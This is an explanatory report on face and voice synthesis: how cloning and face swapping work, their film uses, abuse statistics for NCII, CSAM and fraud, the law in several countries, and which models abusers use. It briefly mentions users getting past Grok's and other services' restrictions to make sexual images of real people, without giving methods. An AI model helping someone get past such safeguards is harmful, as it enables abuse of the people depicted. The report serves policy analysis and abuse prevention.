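# How AI providers decide who gets unrestricted face and voice synthesis

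## How face and voice synthesis serves both film production and abuse

Face synthesis generates or alters images and video to show a chosen person's face. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person's voice to generate new speech in that voice. Both reproduce a likeness, meaning a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. Film studios use them to make actors look younger, repair dialogue and dub performances into other languages. Other people use them to fabricate sexual images of women they know, produce child abuse imagery, or impersonate a son or daughter in a phone call to a parent.

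Companies that sell access to face and voice synthesis models usually set default limits. A content filter may reject nudity or gore, or block the names of well-known people. A studio shooting a biography or a horror film can have good reason to ask the company to lift one of those limits. Unrestricted access means access without one or more of the default limits, though rarely without all of them. Deciding which customers get it is difficult, partly because of how the tools work and how little input they need.

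### What each technique needs as input

Speech tools differ mainly in their input. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) distinguishes text-to-speech, which starts from writing, from voice conversion, which starts from one person's recorded speech and produces the same utterance in another person's voice. Speech editing changes, fills in or extends part of a recording. Voice cloning builds a synthetic voice from a small amount of a person's speech. The term probably comes from a project that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease.

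One widespread design for voice cloning works in three steps. First, an audio codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the sample into a string of codes. Next, a model similar to the one behind a chatbot uses those codes and the new text to predict which codes would follow if the speaker had kept talking. Finally, the codec turns the predicted codes back into sound. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because a new voice requires no further training. King's example is VALL-E, a research model trained on 50,000 hours of speech that needs only a three-second sample. The output tends to copy the sample's emotion and room acoustics along with the voice, and the user cannot choose which of these to keep. However, a Scottish accent in the sample is lost in VALL-E's published demonstrations.

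Commercial products now work from similar amounts of audio. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that clones a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Customers need the company's approval and must upload a recorded statement of consent. Microsoft charges $22 per million characters, so a 500-character phone script costs about a cent. King points out that any commercial user would need the speaker's permission anyway, and a speaker who has agreed can usually record far more than a few seconds. Cloning from a short sample is therefore mostly a convenience for a studio, but it matters much more to someone who has only a voicemail greeting or a social media video to work with.

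Face replacement, or face swapping, puts the face from a still image of one person onto another person in a video. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system, StreamingSwap. An encoder compresses the image and video into numerical form. The model then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the video to guide expression, pose, lighting and movement, and the still image to guide identity. It computes only an enlarged region around the face and blends the result back into the original frames.

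Nobody has footage of two people giving exactly the same performance, so the developers train such a model by running real clips through an older face swapper and teaching the new model to turn the fakes back into the originals. A face-recognition network scores how closely the output resembles the right person, and training raises that score. The finished system runs at 20 frames a second on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, and stays stable over videos of up to ten minutes. Its developers name film as one of its uses. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) presents an earlier system as a tool for cinematic production. That system sets the new identity in selected keyframes and fills in the footage between them.

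Reference-image video generation does not need footage of a second person. The user supplies a photograph and a written description, and the model produces a short clip of the person in the photograph doing what the description specifies. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) explains that models anyone can download will animate a single picture in this way. Hardware is the main obstacle for a home user. A widely used image generator runs in 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas the video model Wan2.1 needs 24, the amount in an RTX 4090.

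One photograph shows little of a person's profile or how their face moves, so users who want a closer resemblance fine-tune the model on more pictures of that person. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September 2022, needs three to five images, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A popular alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and stores the adjustment in a small add-on file. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can train these files on consumer hardware and share them separately from the model. Many LoRAs only imitate a drawing style, but the paper also cites a study that found public sites hosting 35,000 fine-tuned variants capable of generating non-consensual images of individuals.

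Lip-synchronised dubbing combines several of these operations. A translator or a translation model translates the dialogue, and a cloned voice speaks it. A video model then regenerates only the area around the mouth, frame by frame, so that the lips match the new sound. This last step is a form of inpainting, which replaces a selected region of an image or video with newly generated content. The inputs are the finished footage, which usually contains enough speech to clone the voice, and a translated script. Developers are also building single models that generate video and sound together. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a way to give such models a chosen voice from one reference clip.

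### Two films from 2024

Robert Zemeckis's *Here* follows its characters across several decades from a single viewpoint, and the same four actors play them throughout. The visual effects supervisor, Kevin Baillie, explains in befores & afters' *‘Here’: A test with Tom Hanks* (2024) that the script called for 53 character-minutes of full face replacement, some of it in shots four minutes long. He judged that conventional computer graphics would cost too much, take too long and probably look wrong. In November 2022 the production filmed Tom Hanks, then in his sixties, on a mock-up of the set and paid several companies to make him look 25, in a test that Metaphysic won.

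Metaphysic's staff collected images of each actor at the right ages from old films, interviews and family photographs, extracted the face in as many expressions and lighting conditions as they could find, and trained neural networks on the results. This is the same approach as the fine-tuned variant, but with a studio's budget. Jo Plaete, who supervised the work at Metaphysic, says early outputs looked like Hanks's brother or cousin, a fault the team called identity leak.

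During the shoot, a faster, lower-resolution version ran on graphics processors in a cabin beside the stage and returned the de-aged picture about six frames late. Hanks checked it after takes and corrected his posture. *Time-Traveling VFX* (Baillie and Plaete, 2025) also mentions a "Youth Mirror" in which the actors rehearsed with their younger faces. Artists later corrected the shots by hand. The networks tended to mistake an older actor's drooping eyelid for a squint, for instance, and for a kiss between two de-aged characters, the artists had to paint out one face, replace the other and put the first back on top. The actors reviewed their younger faces and had a say in how they looked.

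Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones play Hungarians in Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*, and the editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native speaker, wanted pronunciation that other Hungarians would accept. Re-recording the lines in a studio lost the energy of the original takes, so the production turned to Respeecher, a Ukrainian-founded company. According to the company's own account, *Adrien Brody & The Brutalist* (2025), its software mapped individual vowels and consonants from a native speaker's recording of the same words onto the actor's performance, keeping the actor's timing and emotion. Respeecher calls this voice conversion and distinguishes it from full cloning, which can produce a line that nobody performed. It writes that both actors were "fully onboard".

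Accounts differ on how much of the film the software altered. TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI* limits it to one letter, read aloud for roughly two minutes. PC Gamer's *Film director clarifies that historical epic The Brutalist did use AI* quotes Jancsó describing wider use: "Most of their Hungarian dialogue has a part of me talking in there." In Film News' *Director Brady Corbet defends use of AI in The Brutalist*, Corbet says the software was used only on Hungarian dialogue and that no English was changed, which fits either account. Jancsó's description probably deserves more weight because he edited the film and lent it his voice.

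In both productions, the tool altered an actor's real performance, and skilled people spent months on the result. A harasser doesn't need to spend that long, because a clip too crude for a film may still be good enough to humiliate a classmate.

### The main abuses and their scale

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images or video of a real, identifiable adult, made or shared without that adult's consent. Cui and colleagues collected everything posted over 41 days in early 2026 on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where users ask others to make sexual images of particular people. They identified 24,105 synthetic items, nearly 600 a day. A third were videos, and almost 56% showed non-celebrities. These figures are approximate because software did most of the sorting, and the tool that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88% of a 100-image test set.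 Earlier research on dedicated deepfake sites found mostly famous women. Classification error alone cannot explain so large a difference, but part of it reflects the venue, since at least one of those sites accepted only celebrity targets.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of anyone under eighteen. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline that searches for CSAM and gets it taken down, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). AI-generated videos increased fastest, from 13 found in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Because the base was so small, the rise mainly shows that video tools had become good enough to use. The hotline can count only what its analysts find, so the totals are a minimum.

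The best official figure for impersonation fraud comes from the FBI, whose annual report on internet crime gave artificial intelligence its own section for the first time in 2026. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that Americans filed 22,364 complaints with some link to AI and lost nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of all losses in the FBI report. The total includes fake profiles and forged documents as well as cloned voices and videos of loved ones. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of it, which leaves about $261 million for every other kind of fraud, including fake calls from relatives. The FBI thinks the count may be too low, which is plausible because victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic have no reason to mention AI.

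Political deception, such as a fabricated speech by a candidate or an invented order from an official, is harder to measure. Hotlines and fraud bureaus can count the cases that victims and analysts report, but most people who hear a fake speech will never file a complaint, and the damage lies in what they come to believe. The nearest official figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which recorded $797.9 million lost in 2025 to criminals who posed as government officials. That figure measures theft rather than political deception, and it covers every method of impersonation, synthetic or not.

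### The same request, twice

A film studio and a fraudster could send a voice model the same request, consisting of a twelve-second recording of a young woman and the text "Mum, it's me. I've had an accident and I need you to send money." The studio is making a thriller about phone fraud, and the woman is an actor who has signed a contract for a digital replica, the film industry's term for a synthetic performance that reproduces an identifiable person. The fraudster took the recording from the woman's social media page and has her mother's telephone number. The model returns the same speech in both cases, and the input doesn't show whether the woman agreed, what the customer wants the line for or who will hear it.

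Face replacement has the same gap. StreamingSwap's training rewards resemblance to the person in the still, but its objective has no term for that person's consent. Luo and colleagues built the system on the published parameters of an earlier model, DreamID-V. According to *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), a proposal for improving face-swap training data, the licence on DreamID-V's released files requires users to obtain explicit consent from identifiable individuals, and users accept this condition by clicking on it.

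A provider can settle some cases by inspecting the output. A sexual image of a child is illegitimate regardless of who requests it because, as Mai and colleagues put it, such material is never consensual. The provider can therefore block it for every customer. With adult nudity, a filter can detect a naked body but cannot establish whether the adult is a real person or whether that person consented. Leaving the filter on stops both the abuser and the studio whose lead actor has consented to a digitally altered love scene, while turning it off for everyone serves both. To tell them apart, the provider needs evidence from outside the request about the customer and the person depicted.

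### Who can set limits

The developer trains the model and makes the earliest choices, which are whether to keep pornography in the training data, what safeguards to add after training and in what form to release the model. An API provider, often the developer itself, runs a model on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface. A reseller offers another company's model to its own customers, frequently inside an editing or dubbing product, so the API provider may know only the reseller's account and not the person typing the request. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host models and LoRA files for download and can refuse or remove them. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks, because a small number of each supply many more modifiers, app makers and individual users. Some of those app makers have no interest in limits. Mai and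 colleagues cite an estimate that websites for undressing people in photographs draw more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

How much any of these companies can do depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer receives only its output. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers produced by training, and then run and modify the model without the developer's involvement.

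Two image generators from 2022 show the practical difference. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind its own interface. As Kamachee and colleagues recount, the company filtered prompts and finished images, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and continued to update its defences after launch. Four months later, Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.0 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual content. The filter ran on the user's computer, and the user could switch it off.

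Developers of open-weight models can do something to limit abuse by removing sexual material from the training data and asking for contact details before a download. Mai and colleagues observe that collecting these details records who obtained the model but cannot constrain what they do afterwards. Withdrawing a model does not work well either. For example, Kamachee and colleagues found a website that archives models and content from Civitai in order to defeat moderation there.

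The two categories also overlap, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it with filters, accounts and logs. It can then grant a film studio wider permissions, monitor how the studio uses them and revoke them. It can't control a customer who leaves and downloads the same model, because the developer made a single decision about access for all future users when it published the parameters.

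## What the law already settles

The law forbids some content no matter who requests it, so providers do not need to assess the customer in those cases. Legislators have also begun to regulate providers themselves, who can now break the law through their own design choices as well as through a customer's conduct. The rules fall into four groups: bans on content, bans on tools, duties to verify or label, and rights over a person's likeness. They differ by country, and several of the most important changed in the second half of 2026.

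### Bans on content

The ban on CSAM comes closest to being universal. In England and Wales, as Mai and colleagues explain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic fakes, and a 2009 statute covers cartoons, illustrations and other unrealistic images. American law is narrower. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene synthetic depictions. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value, and no filter can measure either.

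The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a provider may refuse sexual images of children everywhere, including images that an American court might protect. Platforms that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

For intimate images of adults, legality depends on consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a US federal crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic, but not to create or possess them. England and Wales also criminalised creating them, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and never shares it commits an offence in London, but in the United States only if a state law covers the act. This difference is awkward for API providers because their servers generate the image,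 but the US federal crime is distributing it, which happens later and where the provider can't see it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and invites complaints about platforms that miss the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The duty concerns sites where users post material, so it probably covers a company that runs a public gallery of its customers' creations but not one that only returns files through an API.

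Fraud using a synthetic voice is already a crime, so it needs no special statute. Some states also have specific laws on political impersonation. The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026) lists New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey among the states with rules on synthetic election material, and advises companies to review those rules separately from the ones on commercial impersonation.

### Bans on tools

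The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences aimed at image generators for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for non-consensual intimate images. The CSAM offence covers programs and services that someone made with the intention of producing such material, not everything capable of producing it. Texas prohibits AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, and Tennessee criminalises tools designed for it. A general-purpose video model with real commercial uses should fall outside all of these laws, even if it is popular with abusers.

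Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the generator offences in either country. When a model's purpose is unclear, they expect future cases to rely on context, such as where the model circulated, how its makers advertised it and what prompts or filenames investigators find with it. An "undress" preset or a suggestive advertisement could therefore create more legal risk for a provider than the model's capabilities do.

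Other laws take the provider's precautions into account. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 lets the attorney general sue a provider that lacked "reasonable safeguards". The European Union has gone further by banning nudification apps. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, added it late in the legislative process, in March 2026, to a package of amendments to the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those amendments became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

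Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given explicit and specific consent to the generation. It also covers CSAM. Because the text includes audio, a voice-cloning company has to consider it too. A provider infringes the ban if it intends its system for this purpose. It also infringes if three things are true together:

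- the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or capabilities;
- a user can get it without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

A customer, by contrast, infringes only by using the system for the purpose of making the material.

Under this wording, a studio whose lead actor has explicitly agreed may generate a love scene. But a provider that switches off its nudity filter for that studio still needs another way to stop non-consensual output, such as limiting the account to the consenting actor's face. For developers of open-weight models, much will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. Adding a LoRA from a public website takes only a few minutes, but a developer might still argue that it qualifies.

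The regulation exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity, so regrading the colour of an existing nude scene should be safe. A provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption for face swaps, because a different person now appears to be naked, even though the body on screen stays the same.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of up to €700,000.

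### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

The Minnesota Legislature passed the broadest American law, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in May 2026. It bars anyone who controls a website, program or service from letting a user "nudify" a picture, defined as realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The ban applies regardless of the provider's or user's intent. It covers downloads as well as access and use, so it appears to include sites that host open-weight tools. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages.

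The statute has no exception for consent, so as written it would stop a one-click service from generating the same love scene that EU law permits. A studio would have a better argument under the exemption for tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. Compositing software operated by a visual effects artist could reasonably qualify, but an API that accepts a photograph and one line of text could not.

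xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued in July. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Civil libertarians do not all agree. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supported the bill as a civil penalty on the owners of harmful software. Masnick has the stronger case on the drafting, because a ban that ignores consent reaches adults who want to alter pictures of themselves.

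The courts have yet to settle the point. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's anti-nudification law (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). News reports describe the whole law as suspended, but xAI's original motion sought only to stop enforcement against xAI, so any other provider should have a lawyer read the order before relying on it.

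### What regulators expected of xAI

xAI brought the Minnesota case. Regulators had already opened several cases of their own in January 2026, after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated X, the social network that carries Grok, because the UK's Online Safety Act imposes duties on search services and on services where users share content. It examined whether X had reassessed the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, taken appropriate steps to keep people from seeing such content, and removed it quickly. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop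 creating and distributing the images.

Ofcom and the Commission both looked at what the company did before launch. A provider that plans to lift a default limit, even for one customer, should therefore write its risk assessment first and keep it. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections", and MPR News reports that the company has begun suing users who allegedly evaded them. These lawsuits may deter some people, but they come after the image has been made, so they would carry little weight under an EU test based on prevention.

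Proving that a model can't produce CSAM is also hard, because somebody has to try to make it do so, and the attempt may itself be a crime. US law has no exemption for such tests. The UK's 2026 Act lets the government authorise organisations to run them, but Mai and colleagues report that the scheme is not yet operating.

### Duties to verify and label

China's rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for generated and altered media, took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. A provider that offers editing of faces or voices must prompt the user to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. This duty also applies to companies that supply the underlying technology, so it can cover an API provider behind somebody else's app. The provider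 only has to prompt the user, which is a weaker requirement than a consent check, in which the provider itself verifies the agreement. The nearest American counterpart to the identity rule is a 2024 proposal that cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

In the EU, providers must mark synthetic images, video and audio in a machine-readable format. Abreu Advogados' *Digital omnibus regulation on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the transparency duties. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, and fines reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The law, as quoted by Jarovsky, exempts standard editing assistance and systems that do not substantially alter the input. De-aging an actor or changing her spoken words is unlikely to qualify. A provider serving Europe therefore can't let trusted studios remove the machine-readable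 mark, although it might let them turn off a nudity filter.

EU law separately requires anyone who uses the system to make a deepfake to disclose that the material is artificial. The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment of the work, so a line in the credits is more natural than a banner across the picture.

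Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their facial geometry. People can sue violators themselves, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. A provider that compares an actor's live face with a reference photograph, to confirm that the right person has consented, may well be collecting such a scan. If so, it needs the actor's written release for the check as well as her permission for the replica.

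### Rights over a likeness

The right of publicity is the main law for most uses of a face or voice in film, which are neither sexual nor fraudulent. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and other recognisable traits. In the United States it comes from state law, and 35 states recognised it by 2020. Calling a cloned voice a "soundalike" is no defence, because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that Ford had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backing singer to imitate her in an advertisement. A jury awarded her $400,000.

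These cases mostly create legal risk for the advertiser or the studio. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends liability to anyone who distributes technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The provider of a general voice-cloning API with consent checks can argue that its primary purpose is something else. That argument is much harder to make for a LoRA file trained to reproduce one singer, and it might also be harder for the website that hosts the file.

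For new performances from 1 January 2025, a California law voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work if the clause does not describe the use with reasonable specificity and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. A signed contract is therefore not always valid consent, and a provider that accepts one should read the clause on replicas. A second law protects dead performers, whose rights last 70 years after death in California.

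*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES bill on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. The bill would give every individual a national property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance, make companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas, and require platforms to remove them on notice. *$750.000 за дипфейк* (Antipov, 2026) adds that licences could last at most ten years, or five for a minor, and that damages could reach $750,000. The bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law, and the House committee had not taken up the companion bill when Donaldson wrote.

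The bill excludes news, parody and criticism, but its critics doubt this is enough. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, warns that platforms facing large penalties will delete lawful satire to be safe. This worry is reasonable, since a platform loses very little by wrongly removing a joke but may end up in court for wrongly keeping a replica. Three Republican senators who let the bill through also raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

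Europe has no common likeness right either. In 2025 the Danish government announced a plan to use copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic imitations, with exceptions for parody and satire. Denmark was still working on the bill in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*). British law punishes sexual deepfakes severely but gives actors no general right to stop other kinds. Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and other actors signed an open letter from their union, Equity, calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes (Euronews, 30 November 2026, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*).

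### How the law changes the product

When rules vary by place, a provider can follow the strictest ones everywhere or turn features off by location. The text-to-speech company Speechify (2026) does some of both. According to its changelog, its API blocks voice-cloning requests from jurisdictions where cloning "is not available", even on paid plans. The changelog does not list the jurisdictions or give a reason, but a biometric law like Illinois's is a plausible one.

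Speechify's block relies on the location of the internet address that sends the request. If a customer's own server makes the call, Speechify checks the server's location instead of the end user's, so an app with servers in a permitted country can serve people in a blocked one. Existing voices keep working everywhere. The block may satisfy a law about collecting voice data, but it does little to stop someone determined to clone a voice.

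Speechify now requires all customers to submit a recording of the speaker reading a phrase it issues. It also opened a public endpoint that reports whether a clip carries its watermark. The company cites California's AI Transparency Act as the reason for the endpoint, though the change applies to customers in every country.

None of these laws requires a provider to serve a lawful customer. Satire, news and consensual adult work are mostly legal, and courts protect them from government restrictions, but a company can still decline them. The following table separates the cases left to providers from those the law has decided, as of December 2026.

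| Use | Legal position | Consequence for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden to every customer** | | |
| Sexual images of children | Illegal almost everywhere; US law protects some wholly synthetic images | Block for all customers and report known cases |
| Sexual images or audio of an identifiable adult without consent | EU bans tools that lack safeguards; England and Wales ban creating the images; US federal law bans distributing them | Block, and keep evidence that the block works |
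| A cloned voice or face used for fraud | Illegal under ordinary fraud law | Refuse and close the account |
| A service intended for nudification or CSAM | Illegal in the EU and UK; some US states have similar bans; Minnesota's is on hold | Do not build, advertise or resell it |
| **Allowed with consent** | | |
| Replica of a living performer | Lawful with a valid licence; California requires a specific description of the use if the performer had no lawyer or union | Check the consent and the contract clause |
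| Replica of a dead performer | Depends on the state; rights last 70 years in California | Ask for the estate's permission |
| Nude or sexual scene with a consenting adult | Lawful in the EU with explicit consent; Minnesota's text has no consent exception | May refuse; if not, restrict the account to the people who agreed |
| **Left to the provider's judgement** | | |
| Satire and parody of public figures | Broadly protected in the US; some states restrict election deepfakes | Decide whether to lift the block on famous names, and label in the EU |
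| News and documentary reconstruction | Usually lawful; the NO FAKES bill would exempt news reporting | Consider whether viewers could mistake it for real footage |
| Adult work with invented adults | Outside NCII law if nobody is identifiable; obscenity and age-check laws may apply | Decide whether to offer it, and check for accidental resemblance |
| Gore and violence in fiction | Mostly lawful | Decide by customer and project |

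## Which tools abusers use

A gate is a condition a customer must meet before a provider switches on a capability, so it can stop only misuse that depends on getting that capability from the provider. If abusers run models entirely on their own computers, refusing them an API account achieves little. If they use websites that rent a model from another company, that company has much more influence. Researchers have fairly good evidence about which tools abusers use to make sexual images and videos, but far less about the tools they use to clone voices.

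### The models behind one 4chan board

Cui and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files. After software discarded the pictures without sexual content, Hive AI's commercial detector flagged 13,539 images as wholly generated. A second detector, which the researchers trained on 206 pictures from the board, found another 2,363 "undress" images, in which someone had used AI to remove or replace the clothing in a real photograph. The researchers also counted all 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. This gave a total of 24,105 abusive items, 55.8% of which showed non-celebrities.

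Hive's detector also lists the models most likely to have produced a picture. The researchers attributed each wholly generated image to the top model on the list. For each video, they ran the detector on five random frames and took the majority answer. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of these images and Flux, another image model, for 15.3%. Wan, a video model from Alibaba, accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and HunyuanVideo was second with 7.3%. Anyone can download versions of all these models.

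It is less clear how reliable the attributions are. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Hive separates generated pictures from real ones well, but they report no test of whether it identifies the right model. The videos' lengths offer some independent support, since three quarters of them last between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds and Wan 2.1's official examples produce clips of 5.06 seconds.

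The researchers left the undress images out of the attribution because most of each picture is still an authentic photograph. Detectors often classify such pictures as real, and a detector that misses the edit can't identify the model behind it. The omission matters because commercial nudification websites sell this kind of edit, but it is too small to overturn the result. Even if Stable Diffusion models produced none of the undress images, they would still account for about 36% of all the images.

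A larger uncertainty is where the models ran, because Hive's label identifies only the model. A picture labelled Stable Diffusion might have been made on the poster's own graphics card or through a paid website that runs the same model. Alibaba's video models are also available both ways, and Cui and colleagues use API prices for the Wan2.7 series to show that a video clip costs about 17 times as much as an image. Their figures are good evidence that open-weight models produce most of the material on the board, but weaker evidence that the people posting it run those models themselves.

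The choice of platform also affects which tools a study finds. For *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, followed links across more than 30 platforms. On X, it found more than 5,700 direct links to commercial nudification sites, and users also sent requests directly to Grok. On 4chan and Telegram, links led mostly to guides and open-source software. A study like Cui and colleagues' would probably have found many more hosted tools on X. People who have already bought a picture from a website also have no need to ask for one on 4chan. Neither study had access to private groups.

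Cui and colleagues found links to Grok and Meta AI on the board, and a small number of cases in which users had got around the restrictions of a general-purpose service. The number may be small because the restrictions work or because abusers prefer to run their own models, and a count of finished images can't show which.

### Search counts for video models

In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues selected the ten families of general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They counted search results for each model's name in three general Reddit communities for AI art and three sexual ones, on Civitai, and on the website that archives Civitai's models. They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the non-sexual results, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more prominent in sexual material than elsewhere.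 The table gives their results for three of the ten.

| Where they searched | Model | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
| | Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 1.90 |
| | HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 |
| Model variants on Civitai and the archive | Wan 2.x | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| | Stable Video Diffusion | 8.8% | 7.8% | 0.89 |
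| | HunyuanVideo | 23.7% | 15.9% | 0.67 |
| Videos on Civitai | Wan 2.x | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |
| | HunyuanVideo | 3.3% | 4.9% | 1.48 |

These counts measure abuse only indirectly. The researchers did not look for non-consensual images, for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for abuse. A video of an invented character therefore counts as much as one of somebody's colleague. Searches for "Wan" can also return unrelated posts, because it is a surname as well as a model. Stable Video Diffusion dates from 2023, so it had longer to accumulate posts, which may explain why it leads on Reddit but is not among the leading models in the 4chan data.

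Even so, two quite different methods both identify Wan as the main open-weight tool for sexual video. Wan also makes almost as large a share of the other videos on Civitai, so abusers there seem to be using the same free model as everybody else.

Kamachee and colleagues chose only open-weight models for their main comparison, so the table cannot show how much sexual video comes from hosted ones. They ran the same Reddit search for Grok Imagine, a hosted generator from xAI that deliberately allowed sexual video. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in the sample in November 2025, before users applied Grok to photographs of real women and children around the new year. Its ratio was 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. (These ratios are lower than those in the table, apparently because they compare raw counts instead of shares.) Hosting a model doesn't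 deter people who want sexual content if the provider is willing to supply it.

### Nudification websites and apps

In March 2026, ISD identified 181 websites that let a user upload a photograph of a real person and receive a sexual image or video. Their monthly unique visitors added up to about 40 million, including more than 9 million for the largest site. These figures overstate the number of abusers, because one person can visit several sites and some visitors only look. Most sites give away one to five images and then charge, typically $0.10 to $0.50 per image or $10 to $20 a month. Two of the 163 sites that opened from a British address verified that the user was an adult.

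The market is also more concentrated than the number of sites suggests. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least a dozen groups of websites with signs of a common operator, such as the same icon file. Some operators run several brands for different audiences, which also leaves them with another site if one domain goes offline.

Less is known about the models behind these sites. ISD writes that the tools typically build on Stable Diffusion or Flux. That would fit with a report in Fortune (2023), in which the social network analysis firm Graphika said that free open-source models had made the apps' output much more realistic. Open-weight models also make commercial sense for operators, who need nobody's approval to run them and can remove any filter.

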